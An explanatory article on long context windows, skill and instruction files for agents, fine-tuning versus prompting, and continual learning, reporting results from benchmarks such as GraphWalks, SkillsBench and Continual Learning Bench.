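GraphWalks, a test by OpenAI, shows what happens when finding a passage is only part of the task. A graph here is a set of points joined by arrows, and the prompt lists the arrows in no helpful order. Suppose the list contains these four:

- A → B
- A → C
- B → D
- C → E

One type of question asks for a point's parents, which are all the points with an arrow leading directly to it. The only parent of D is B. The other type, called breadth-first search (BFS), gives a starting point and asks which points are a certain number of steps away. D and E are two steps from A. To find them, the model first has to find B and C and then search the list again for each. In the real test, the list can run to a million tokens.

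The score, F1, combines precision, P, and recall, R, as chrF does, but gives them equal weight:

F1 = 100 × 2PR / (P + R)

A model that lists ten points, eight of them correct, when there are ten to find, scores 80.

Agentpedia, a website about AI tools, gives the results from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, which came out in June 2026. The table lists them beside GPT-6 Astra's MRCR scores.

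| Model | Task | Shorter input | Longest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Reproduce one of eight similar items | 100% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
| Mythos 5 | Find a point's parents | not given | 97.5 (1 million) |
| Mythos 5 | Find points several steps away | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Find points several steps away | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |

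Mythos 5 scored 18 points lower on BFS than on parents, with the same length and kind of input. Its window was large enough, and it could find individual arrows in a million tokens almost perfectly. It had trouble repeatedly using what it found to search again without losing anything. On BFS, both Anthropic models fell short of a perfect score by more than twice as much at a million tokens as at 256,000. Some of this decline may be because a bigger graph is a harder problem, rather than because a longer text is harder to read.

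Few developers offer windows beyond a million tokens, and there is less evidence about how well these longer windows work. Mirendil, whose Fern 0.1 has a window of 10 million tokens, reports the same pattern at full length: the model scores lower on multi-hop questions than on retrieving a single item. All of these results were reported by the developers themselves and come from artificial tests. They are good evidence that the leading models can retrieve information from any part of a long input, but much weaker evidence about how well the models would apply a million tokens of lending rules.

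### Usable length depends on the task

A model's usable length is the longest input with which it still does a task well. If S(n) is the model's score on inputs of n tokens and t is the lowest score the evaluator chooses to accept, the usable length is the largest n for which S is at least t at every length up to n.

At a threshold of t = 90, Mythos 5 has a usable length of a million tokens for finding parents. For BFS, it passes at 256,000 tokens and fails at a million, so its usable length is somewhere in between. Lowering t to 75 makes the whole window usable for both tasks. Opus 4.8 fails BFS at a million tokens even at t = 75. On CL-bench, no model has a usable length at either threshold, since scores are far below 75 even in the shortest contexts. A single figure for usable length, like those in model comparisons, is meaningless without the task and the threshold.

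The amount of text that an answer depends on also makes a large difference. Gonzales distinguishes between questions that need one fact, questions that need every passage and questions that need every pair of passages. Suppose the bank has a million tokens of policies, divided into 2,000 passages of 500 tokens each. To find the fee for a lost card, the model needs one passage. To describe how the bank's lending policy has changed over the years, it may need to take all 2,000 into account. If the bank wants to know whether any two passages contradict each other, the number of pairs is:

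2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000

A model doesn't have to compare every passage at once, so Gonzales went too far in calling questions about pairs impossible. The 0.04% score Gonzales cites is also for GPT-5, which is now more than a year old. If the bank's 2,000 passages cover 100 topics with 20 passages each, comparing passages only within a topic leaves 190 pairs per topic, or 19,000 in total. The bank could have the model sort the passages by topic and then check each group of 10,000 tokens separately. That would take a hundred short prompts instead of one long one, and it would miss contradictions between topics, such as a mortgage rule that conflicts with a rule about staff discounts. The long window is still useful for a second pass to find those.

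## Specialising one general model with instruction files

Most tasks at the bank need very little of its million tokens of policies. An agent handling a disputed payment needs only the dispute procedure and perhaps a form. Several companies therefore specialise a general model by storing procedures as files and loading each one only when a task needs it. The older approach, training a separate model for each field, has become less popular but still performs better in some comparisons.

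### How a skill file loads

A skill file contains instructions for one kind of task and often sits in a folder with scripts and reference documents. Anthropic introduced its version, Agent Skills, in October 2025. *Building agents with Skills* (2026) explains that the company stopped building a separate agent for each field because one agent that could write code and use files could do almost any digital work. But that agent lacked professional experience, and Anthropic compares it to a mathematical genius working out a tax return from first principles.

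Anthropic's *Agent Skills* describes three stages of loading. For a skill on disputed payments, they would work like this:

1. At the start of a session, the software puts the name and description of every installed skill into the prompt. Each takes about 100 tokens. The bank's description might be "Handles card payments that a customer does not recognise. Use when a customer disputes a charge."
2. If a request matches the description, the agent reads the skill's main file, `SKILL.md`, into its window. Anthropic gives a size of under 5,000 tokens for this file.
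3. The main file can refer to other files, such as a guide to the refund form, and the agent reads only those it needs. It can also run a script, for instance to calculate a refund deadline. The script's output enters the window, but its code does not.

If the bank had 200 skills of 5,000 tokens each, loading them all would fill a million-token window. Their descriptions would take only 20,000 tokens. The descriptions stay unchanged at the start of the prompt and the instructions are added later, so loading a skill doesn't invalidate the cache.

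Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025. Willison reported that within days OpenAI had added skills to the documentation of its coding agent, Codex. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skills in spring 2026, although some may appear in more than one of its sources. A stranger's skill can contain malicious instructions or code, so Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* advises users to check every file in it before using it.

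### Expert-written and self-written skills

Li and colleagues tested skills on 87 tasks from eight fields, such as detecting network intrusions and analysing company filings. Most of the tasks would take a specialist one to four hours, and 28 would take longer. They ran 18 combinations of a model and an agent program, three times per task without skills and three times with skills written by experts. A skill could explain how to solve a type of problem but could not contain the answer to the test task. The prompts never named the skills, so the agent had to find them from their descriptions. Automatic tests checked the results.

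Expert-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. With three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills and then do the task using only those skills. The table gives pass rates in per cent.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Expert-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
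| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The agent did worse with skills it had written itself than with no skills. Sometimes it never opened them, sometimes writing them took effort away from the task, and sometimes it confidently wrote skills that were wrong. *SoK* (2026) describes an earlier version of the benchmark, in which the average loss was only 1.3 points. The size of the loss evidently depends on the set-up, but there was no benefit in either version.

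The average gain from expert-written skills probably overstates the gain on a typical task, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also did not run a control with irrelevant text of the same length. Still, extra text alone is very unlikely to explain the largest gains, such as the rise in pass rate from zero to 81.5% on one intrusion-detection task.

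Skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7). Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, which covers programming much better than specialised laboratory procedures. Many-shot prompting similarly produced large gains in Bemba and small ones in German.

Long skills helped much less than short ones. Compact and standard-length skills raised pass rates by 19.0 and 21.5 points, detailed ones by 14.5, and the most comprehensive by only 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 or 19 for tasks with fewer. But tasks that need four or more skills may be harder, so this comparison can't show that the extra text caused the smaller gain.

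The agents' own records are better evidence. On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills lowered the pass rate, by up to 7.4 points. The usual cause was a skill that prescribed one correct but laborious procedure without stating when a simpler one would do. Some agents then did a lot of unnecessary work or abandoned a better approach of their own, and others got stuck with a program they couldn't debug.

Agents in this benchmark usually opened the right skill, but they had only a few to choose from. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made the choice harder on 84 of the same tasks. Performance dropped when agents had to decide which skills to load, and again when the researchers added irrelevant skills from a collection of 34,000. For a bank with 200 skills, the skill descriptions may therefore matter as much as the instructions.

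### Instruction files for code

Many software projects now include a simpler kind of instruction file, named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents normally load at the start of every session. *Agent READMEs* (2025) gives a 21-line example from a bioinformatics project, with sections on running commands, code style and folder layout. Some agents load part of this material only when they need it. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), Mistral's Vibe loads the top-level file immediately but reads a subfolder's file only when it opens something in that folder.

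*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 little-known repositories. Each agent worked without an instruction file, with the developers' file, and with a file the agent had generated. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and the generated files lowered it by 2%, but neither difference was statistically significant. On 300 tasks from well-known repositories, generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5%.

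Generated files also raised costs by 20% to 23%. With the developers' files, the average cost of a task for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 rose from $1.15 to $1.30. The files averaged 641 words, and rereading one from the cache at each of about 45 steps accounts for only about a cent of that increase.

The rest of the increase came from the extra work agents did to follow the files' instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with less than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. Descriptions of the repository didn't help them find the relevant code any sooner, probably because an agent can explore the folders itself. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that an agent needs and can't find elsewhere in the repository. However, their test measured only whether the code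 worked, and a developer might think code in the house style is worth 15 cents.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) used newer models and also found no clear benefit. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without an instruction file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. With only 15 to 17 tasks, the experiment would have missed a 30-point effect about 40% of the time, so this is weak evidence on its own. The failures are more informative. In one, the agent should have renewed a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that tried again after the login failed. This was a poor design choice that no fact about the repository would have fixed.

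One file, which contained a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, did visibly change how Claude worked. With the warning in its prompt, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished in 23% less time. There were only five such tasks, and the saving was not statistically significant, but it makes sense that this warning would help, because an agent can't find out how long the tests take as quickly as it can list the folders.

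This also helps explain why skills did so much better in *SkillsBench*. Its experts supplied procedures that models often lacked, while many repository files describe things an agent can look up. The bank should write down that "the machine ate my card" goes under branch equipment, but it should not explain what a bank card is.

### A playbook that grows from experience

The agents in *SkillsBench* wrote their skills before attempting the task, so they had no results to learn from. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a model attempts many tasks and records what it learns in a playbook, a list of short entries that stays in the prompt. One model plays three roles:

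1. The generator attempts a task with the current playbook and notes which entries helped or misled it.
2. The reflector reads the record of the attempt, along with any feedback such as an error message or the correct answer, and draws lessons from it.
3. The curator turns the lessons into new entries, and an ordinary program adds them to the playbook. Each entry has counters for how often it helped or did harm. The program also removes entries that nearly repeat one another.

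The curator adds entries without rewriting existing ones, because letting a model rewrite its notes can destroy them. In a test of an earlier method that rewrote all the notes at each step, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without notes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email, and on two tests about financial documents. In the table, GEPA is a program that searches for a better prompt, and the scores are percentages.

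| Material in the prompt | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| Training examples, as many as fit | 46.0 | 69.6 |
| Prompt optimised by GEPA | 46.4 | 72.5 |
| Playbook, built with correct answers | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| Playbook, built without correct answers | 57.2 | 77.1 |

The second row is ordinary many-shot prompting, which barely helped on these tasks. The playbook did far better with the same training data, so having the model work out lessons from that data mattered a great deal. Most of the gain on AppWorld didn't need the full method. The score was still 55.1% with no separate reflector and only one pass over the training tasks.

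The correct answers mattered little on AppWorld, because an agent can see whether its code runs. An agent working on financial documents gets no such signal. In one of the two financial tests, the model labels figures in company accounts with one of 139 categories. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when the model used a playbook that grew during the test without correct answers. A bank that wants an agent to learn from its own work therefore needs some way to tell it which decisions were wrong.

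Building the AppWorld playbook took 357 task attempts and about 2.6 hours, compared with 1,434 attempts and 15 hours for GEPA. In a separate test with GPT-5.1, 92% of the input came from the cache, which cut the input bill by 83%. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets an agent also revise the procedure for building the playbook, and reports that this needs 4.8 times fewer attempts. Zhang and colleagues compared their playbook only with other kinds of prompt, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning on the same tasks would have done better.

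### Do specialist models still win?

In 2023, Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a specialist model with 50 billion weights, trained on about 363 billion tokens of financial text and nearly as much general text. GPT-4, a general model released the same month, soon outscored it on several public tests of financial language.

Medicine has better recent evidence. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing specialised models with different baselines. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 61 models on up to 30 medical tests. The six medical models generally did better than the general models they were built from. One of them, Baichuan-M2, with 32 billion weights, also beat some much larger general models.

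But general frontier models took the top places. On open-ended questions, GPT-5.2 had a win rate (roughly, how often it beat the other models) of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the best medical model, Baichuan-M3. On questions with checkable answers, Baichuan-M3 came eighth, just behind a general open model of the same size. A hospital might therefore choose a medical model if it has to run a small one on its own computers, but it has less reason to if it can use a frontier model.

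Other tests found that medical training doesn't reliably help even at the same size:

- *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident about it.
- *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) put a scientific article in the prompt and asked questions about it. Medical models were mostly no better than the general models they came from.
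- In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), Google's medical model MedGemma did no better on photographs of wounds than Gemma 3, its general counterpart. ChatGPT led with 72.5%.

Specialised models keep an advantage in some areas. In *MEDSYN* (2026), medical models diagnosed 64.1% of heart and lung cases correctly, compared with 60% for commercial general models. MedGemma averaged 78.5% in *PsychiatryBench* (2025), slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%, but it identified specific disorders better than nearly all the general models. The general models in all these tests are at least several months old, and newer ones may have closed these gaps.

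### When providers advise fine-tuning

OpenAI has quickly moved away from fine-tuning. According to Tessl, a software company, OpenAI recommended fine-tuning to businesses in 2025 as the "tailored option" and compared an ordinary GPT model to a shop-bought suit. On 7 May 2026 it closed its fine-tuning service to organisations that had never used it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* states that even active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. According to tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026), OpenAI said that newer models follow instructions well enough for prompting to be cheaper and faster in most cases.

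OpenAI's *Model optimization* still lists reasons to fine-tune alongside the notice that the service is closing:

- training on more examples than a prompt can hold
- saving tokens with shorter prompts
- keeping sensitive data out of every request
- making a small, cheap model good at one task

Larger windows have weakened the first reason, and caching has weakened the second, although the cost still depends on the number of queries. The last reason is probably the strongest for a bank that sorts millions of messages.

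Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) argues for fine-tuning on different grounds. It claims that businesses need models to behave consistently and comply with their policies, and that prompts and retrieval don't change how a model behaves. Microsoft sells a fine-tuning service and Anthropic sells the general model that skills depend on, so neither is neutral. Microsoft also overstates its claim about prompts, since a short file considerably changed how agents behaved in the AGENTS.md tests.

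Instruction files are also easier to maintain. A fine-tuned model depends on its base model, so when the provider retires the base model, the customer has to train and test again. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the end date for fine-tuned versions of o4-mini and recommended an ordinary model, GPT-5.6 Terra, as the replacement. The bank could give a skill file to a new model the same day, though it would still need to test the result.

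### Fine-tuning with the documents present

A bank could also do both, by fine-tuning a model on questions about its policies with the relevant policies in the prompt. However, *Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, August 2026), a paper from Johns Hopkins, argues that a model is less likely to store information in its weights if it can read that information in the prompt during training. Suppose the question is how long a customer has to dispute a payment, and the policy in the prompt states 60 days. The model can lower its loss by learning to copy from the policy, without learning the number itself.

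The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents, and none, four or all eight were from the right field. They then tested each model on new questions with documents supporting the correct answer, with documents supporting a wrong answer, and with no documents.

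The more relevant documents a model had seen in training, the better it did when given supporting documents. But it also did worse without documents and was more likely to choose the wrong answer when given misleading ones. This pattern, which Uzunoglu and colleagues call context addiction, held across model sizes and fields.

To find out where in the model this happens, they fine-tuned only some of the weights, with eight relevant documents in every prompt. When they trained only the feedforward networks, which researchers associate with stored facts, the models performed better without documents and with misleading ones. Models with only the attention layers trained performed better with supporting documents but were easier to mislead.

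They also prove that a longer context can reduce how much a model needs to store. Let I(k) be the least information about a task that the weights must hold for the model to reach a given accuracy with k tokens of context. If the m-token context contains the k-token one, then:

I(m) ≤ I(k) for k < m

The proof is that a model with more context can always ignore the extra tokens and do what it would have done with fewer. This shows only that the weights could hold less, and in practice they don't always do so. When the researchers trained tiny models on artificial tasks, more examples in the prompt made the models rely more on those examples for simple operations on bits and text, but not for single-digit arithmetic.

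A bank that fine-tunes a model this way should therefore also test it with the wrong policy in the prompt, as would happen if retrieval failed. Varying the training prompts might help. Malu and colleagues largely avoided a similar dependence on prompt examples by mixing useful and random ones, but Uzunoglu and colleagues didn't test mixing training questions with and without relevant documents.

The same trade-off might affect a model's original training. The researchers trained models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of long books, varying only the context window's length. Scores on language understanding and on factual questions answered without documents peaked at windows of about 2,000 tokens, and prediction of ordinary text peaked at about 8,000.

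Part of this decline may be due to the short test questions, since the researchers found signs that the best training window depends partly on the length of the test. The decline appeared at all four model sizes they tried, from 20 million to 750 million weights, but frontier models are far larger, learn from much more varied data, and may not train at full window length from the start. The result justifies checking whether long-window training weakens what a large model knows without its prompt, but it is too little evidence to conclude that it does.

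## Learning a job over a sequence of tasks

Continual learning is the ability to get better over a series of tasks without losing what the earlier ones taught. A new clerk at the bank reads the manuals in the first week but becomes really useful months later, after handling hundreds of disputes and hearing which decisions were wrong. A model with the same manuals in its prompt lacks this ability, because it starts every session as it started the last one. Researchers disagree about whether a long enough context window can supply it.

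### Patel's objection and Amodei's reply

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made the best-known case that models can't learn a job over a sequence of tasks in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025). He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and he rated them five out of ten. That would be tolerable in a new employee who went on to learn his taste and his audience's, as his human editors had, but the models stayed at five. He gave a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would learn white-collar jobs as well as a person does.

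Patel compares prompting to teaching the saxophone through written notes. One student tries to play, makes a mistake and leaves. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads notes on what went wrong and then tries. No student will play well at the first attempt, however good the notes become.

The analogy fits notes files and compaction better than it fits a full context window, because a model with the full context can still see every earlier attempt and correction, while the beginner has only a letter. In his essay, Patel describes writing with a model paragraph by paragraph. Its early suggestions were bad, but it started making good ones once he had shown it his own rewrite. The model had learned something about his taste from the context, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Compaction didn't reliably preserve such gains either. Claude Code would often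 undo an optimisation it had worked out with him, because the summary left out the reason for it.

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel put the objection to Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei described in-context learning as like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He pointed out that a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. Training also gives a model much broader knowledge than any employee has. He thought in-context learning and this broad knowledge together might be enough for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though he wasn't sure. Anthropic was also working on continual learning, he said, and he thought it had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two.

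The window has to grow to cover months instead of days. Patel objected that windows had barely grown in two years and that users saw models get worse on very long inputs. Amodei called this an engineering problem, since the developer has to train the model on longer texts and find room for the KV cache. He suggested that models get worse when their inputs are longer than those they were trained on. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 came out nine months later and still has a window of a million tokens. Either the engineering is harder than he implied or too few customers would pay for a longer window.

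Amodei's best example was programming, where customers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel replied that code is special because the codebase acts as an external memory, which most jobs lack. Amodei answered that, with code, reading the codebase into the context window had given the model what a programmer takes six months to learn.

They could both be right. A context window can hold only what somebody has recorded. The bank's software shows exactly how it calculates interest, but there may be no record that the fraud team distrusts a certain retailer's paperwork. Before a model could learn that from its prompt, the bank would have to save the team's chats or ask the clerks to explain their decisions.

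Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in his reply to Patel, *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, that continual learning in Patel's sense makes no difference to the course AI is on. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes him calling it the "ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a problem that captivates researchers even though, in his view, scaling up existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The same article quotes Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning and is much less optimistic. He thinks human-level learning requires a system to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is solving, and absorb the lesson without overwriting old ones.

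Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on Patel's essay that he thought models would fail at most useful tasks even if they could learn on the job, for other reasons such as getting confused. He also thought the gap in learning between models and people was one of degree, with models judging their own work less reliably and learning less from each example.

Patel still held this view in August 2026, when Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* repeated the saxophone analogy and argued that AIs can't do whole jobs by writing files from one session to the next. He thinks the experience has to go into the brain at some point.

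### How much work fits in a window

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated how much experience a window could hold. Suppose an agent records its screen twice a second, at 250 tokens per image. A million tokens then last:

1,000,000 / (250 × 2) = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes

Ten million tokens last less than six hours. At that rate, six months of eight-hour working days would take about 1.8 billion.

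Text takes far less space. Epoch AI assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day at work and also thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute. The thinking comes to 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. Rounding the total up to 100,000 tokens a day gives:

100,000 × 30 × 12 = 36 million tokens a year

This estimate counts weekends as working days. With 230 working days, a year takes 23 million tokens, and a window of 10 million, like Fern 0.1's, would hold about five months. The largest windows are already big enough for a text record of a new employee's probation. That record could not include the employee's thoughts, but an agent's record could include its reasoning, which is already text.

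Keeping a year's record in the context window would be expensive. For a model with the same architecture as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the KV cache for 36 million tokens would take up 11.8 terabytes, the memory of 148 H100 chips. If a provider offered a window of that size at Fable 5.2's price for cached input, each request would cost $7.20. An agent that needed 100 steps to settle a disputed payment would spend $720 on rereading the record.

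The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes a cheaper arrangement, in which the model finishes each task by writing short memories that stay in its window permanently and detailed documentation that it can look up on disk. If a task needs 500,000 tokens of a million-token window, the other half is free for memories. A model that does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each would fill that half in 50 days. If it added only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days, and by then a newer model would probably have inherited the memories and shortened them.

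According to the essay, this doesn't work very well yet because writing good memories is hard. The model has to distinguish what it learned on this job from what it learned in training, then guess how a fresh session will interpret a short note. Developers could train this skill directly by having the model write notes after a task, then scoring a fresh copy's performance with those notes on similar and dissimilar tasks.

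Some skill may be impossible to write down because it is tacit, meaning that people can exercise it but can't fully explain it. Epoch AI accepts that a text summary loses some of this skill, but argues that much larger windows would need less summarising and that models could use idle time to connect and reorganise what they had recorded. Examples can also teach what nobody has managed to explain. The bank's 2,000 labelled messages convey its filing habits without stating a rule, and a record of a thousand fraud decisions might convey an experienced clerk's judgement in the same way. The window would have to contain the decisions themselves and whatever the clerk noticed, but a transcript may not show, for example, the caller's hesitation that made her suspicious.

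### Six tasks with something to discover

Patel relied on his own experience, and Amodei mainly on that of Anthropic and its customers. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models improve over a sequence of related problems. The benchmark, by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin and the company Snorkel AI, is separate from CL-bench, the test with unfamiliar rulebooks. Continual Learning Bench has six tasks, each with a hidden structure shared by all the problems in its sequence. A model can't know this structure from training but can discover it by working through the problems. Two or three experts in each field checked that the task was realistic and that experience ought to help.

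| Task | Problems | What there is to learn | What changes on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring radio channels | 90 scans | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | More channels come into use |
| Fixing bugs | 19 | Where a project keeps its code and how to test it | A second project replaces the first |
| Predicting survival from a fictional disease | 20 datasets | Which traits affect survival | Each of five studies measures and codes different traits |
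| Querying a database | 40 questions | What the tables and columns mean | A migration halfway through |
| Playing poker | 120 hands | The opponent's fixed strategy | The opponent changes four times, and two opponents return |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 years | How fast sales grow by product and city | Only one store's latest year is visible at a time |

The database contains Amazon product reviews, and its designers deliberately made it confusing. The table `g2_reviews` holds electronics reviews, and the column `vrf` marks verified purchases. Prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. Some columns are meant to mislead, such as an outdated average rating filled in for only 30% of office products.

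The model may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores zero. One question is how many verified purchases of electronics there are. A model that has already seen `g2_reviews` and `vrf` needs only one query and scores 0.93. One that has to find them again might need three and score 0.80.

After question 20, updated prices for electronics appear in a new database column, `prc_v2`, but the old column remains. The change is hard to notice because a query that uses the old column still runs and returns a believable but outdated price. A model therefore has to remember what it learned and recognise when it no longer applies.

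A high score on these tasks could come from a strong model that learned nothing. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice on the same problems. The stateful run carries over what happened earlier, and the stateless run starts afresh each time. Normalised gain is the improvement as a share of the room for improvement:

gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

If a system averages 0.40 with its history and 0.20 without it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is:

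(0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25

On the database questions, Claude Code averaged 0.551 with its history and 0.205 without it, a gain of 44%.

Gain measures only improvement, so a system that performs badly can still have a high gain. In the survival task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the lowest score of any system but the largest gain, because its stateless run had done even worse.

### Full history against memory systems

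The simplest method keeps the full history in the context window. Asawa and colleagues compared it with several others. With the notepad, the model keeps its own notes, which are added to the next prompt. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE is the playbook method that Zhang and colleagues tested on AppWorld. Claude Code runs one long conversation and compacts it as it grows. The table gives each method's average gain across the six tasks, in per cent, from the June paper and the revised leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page in late November.

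| Method | Model | Gain, paper | Gain, leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 24.1 | $30 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 24.1 | $39 |
| Notepad | Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 18.2 | $32 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 18.9 | $18 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 22.4 | $18 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 | $14 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 7.7 | $63 |

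Full history with Sonnet 4.6 came first in the paper, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that it outperforms dedicated memory systems. It clearly outperformed ACE, which gained less than half as much with the same model at more than three times the cost. But the conclusion doesn't hold for Mem0, which matched full history in the paper and leads it on the leaderboard at the same cost. Claude Code is now level with full history too. None of the memory systems seems to have clearly improved on keeping the full history, at least while it still fits in the context window.

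The learning was also uneven across tasks. Calculated from the paper's totals for each task, Sonnet 4.6's gains with its full history were 71% in sales forecasting, 25% in the database task, 24% in radio monitoring, 23% in bug fixing, 7% in survival prediction and 3% in poker. Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of the 25.4% average, which would be 16% without it.

Sales forecasting is also the task where memory helps most directly. The stateless forecaster has only one year of sales from one store, which is almost no evidence about growth. The stateful one also has data from earlier years and other cities, so its advantage comes more from keeping records than from getting better at forecasting. Radio monitoring is similar, since much of the work is keeping a list of channels that have gone quiet.

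In poker, the model has to change its behaviour to suit its opponents. One opponent calls every bet, so the right response is to bet heavily on good hands and never bluff. An expert who knew all the opponents' strategies would win 9.5 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. Sonnet 4.6 won 2.6 with no memory of earlier hands and 2.8 with memory of them all, a difference well within the margin of error. With the notepad, it won only 1.0, so its notes were worse than no memory, much as self-written skills were worse than none in *SkillsBench*.

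### Stale beliefs and overcorrection

Models often stuck to wrong conclusions from early in the database task, even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. In other tasks, they instead gave too much weight to whatever had happened last.

In one run of the sales task, the agent scored 0.945 and decided that it had overestimated demand in New York. It cut its forecast for a king-size bed frame to about 228 sales a year for the next five years. The next score was almost the same, 0.936, but the agent now decided that its forecast had been too low. It predicted 321 sales in the following year, growing by about 16% annually, which raised its forecast for 2039 from about 228 to 499. An experienced forecaster would have compared both rounds with the long-run trend, which the agent had also seen.

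The agent can also fail to use what it has recorded. In the fifteenth dataset of the survival task, 28 of the 36 patient groups were defined by traits that the current study hadn't measured. Earlier studies had measured them, and the agent's notes referred to those studies. But the agent dismissed the groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the current study's average survival rates. This scored 0.005, when perfect knowledge would score about 0.16. No system learned much in this task. The task gives no scores between datasets, so the agent has to notice that the studies fit together.

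To separate remembering from adapting, Asawa and colleagues split the gain into that on the first problem after each change, when the system has only older experience to draw on, and that on the problems that follow. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on the first problem, although everything it had seen was still in its window. Its trouble was applying old experience to a new situation, so a longer window would not obviously help. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad carried over the most, but adapted less well afterwards.

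The benchmark's sequences run from 12 to 120 problems, far short of six months in a job. It leaves out methods that update the weights, so it can't show whether the remedy Patel wants would do better. Each system did the stateless run only once per task, and the stated margins of error don't account for chance variation in that run. With 19 bugs, solving one more or one fewer can noticeably change the gain. The newest models on the leaderboard are still Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and Snorkel AI is still collecting human scores for some of the tasks.

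### Longer sequences and whole jobs

*Measure Learning at Steady State* (Bajaj, 2026) addressed the first of these limits by testing two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 174 questions about a single Formula 1 database that never changed. The models answered either in a new chat for each question or in one chat that kept growing. A third version compacted the chat whenever it passed 25,000 tokens.

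| Model and method | Queries per question, last 40 | Correct answers out of 174 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, new chats | 5.1 | 65–67 | about $4.50 |
| Luna, full history | 0.95 | 74 | $9.92 |
| Luna, compaction | 1.18 | 71 | $12.73 |
| Terra, new chats | 3.85 | 63 | $3.63 |
| Terra, full history | 1.08 | 87 | $11.10 |
| Terra, compaction | 1.25 | 81 | $14.21 |

With the full history, both models soon needed only about one query per question. But the history grew to around 100,000 tokens, and rereading it cost far more than the saved queries were worth, even with caching. Compaction kept the history below about 32,000 tokens and preserved most of the benefit, but it cost even more because each summary costs money to write and invalidates the cache.

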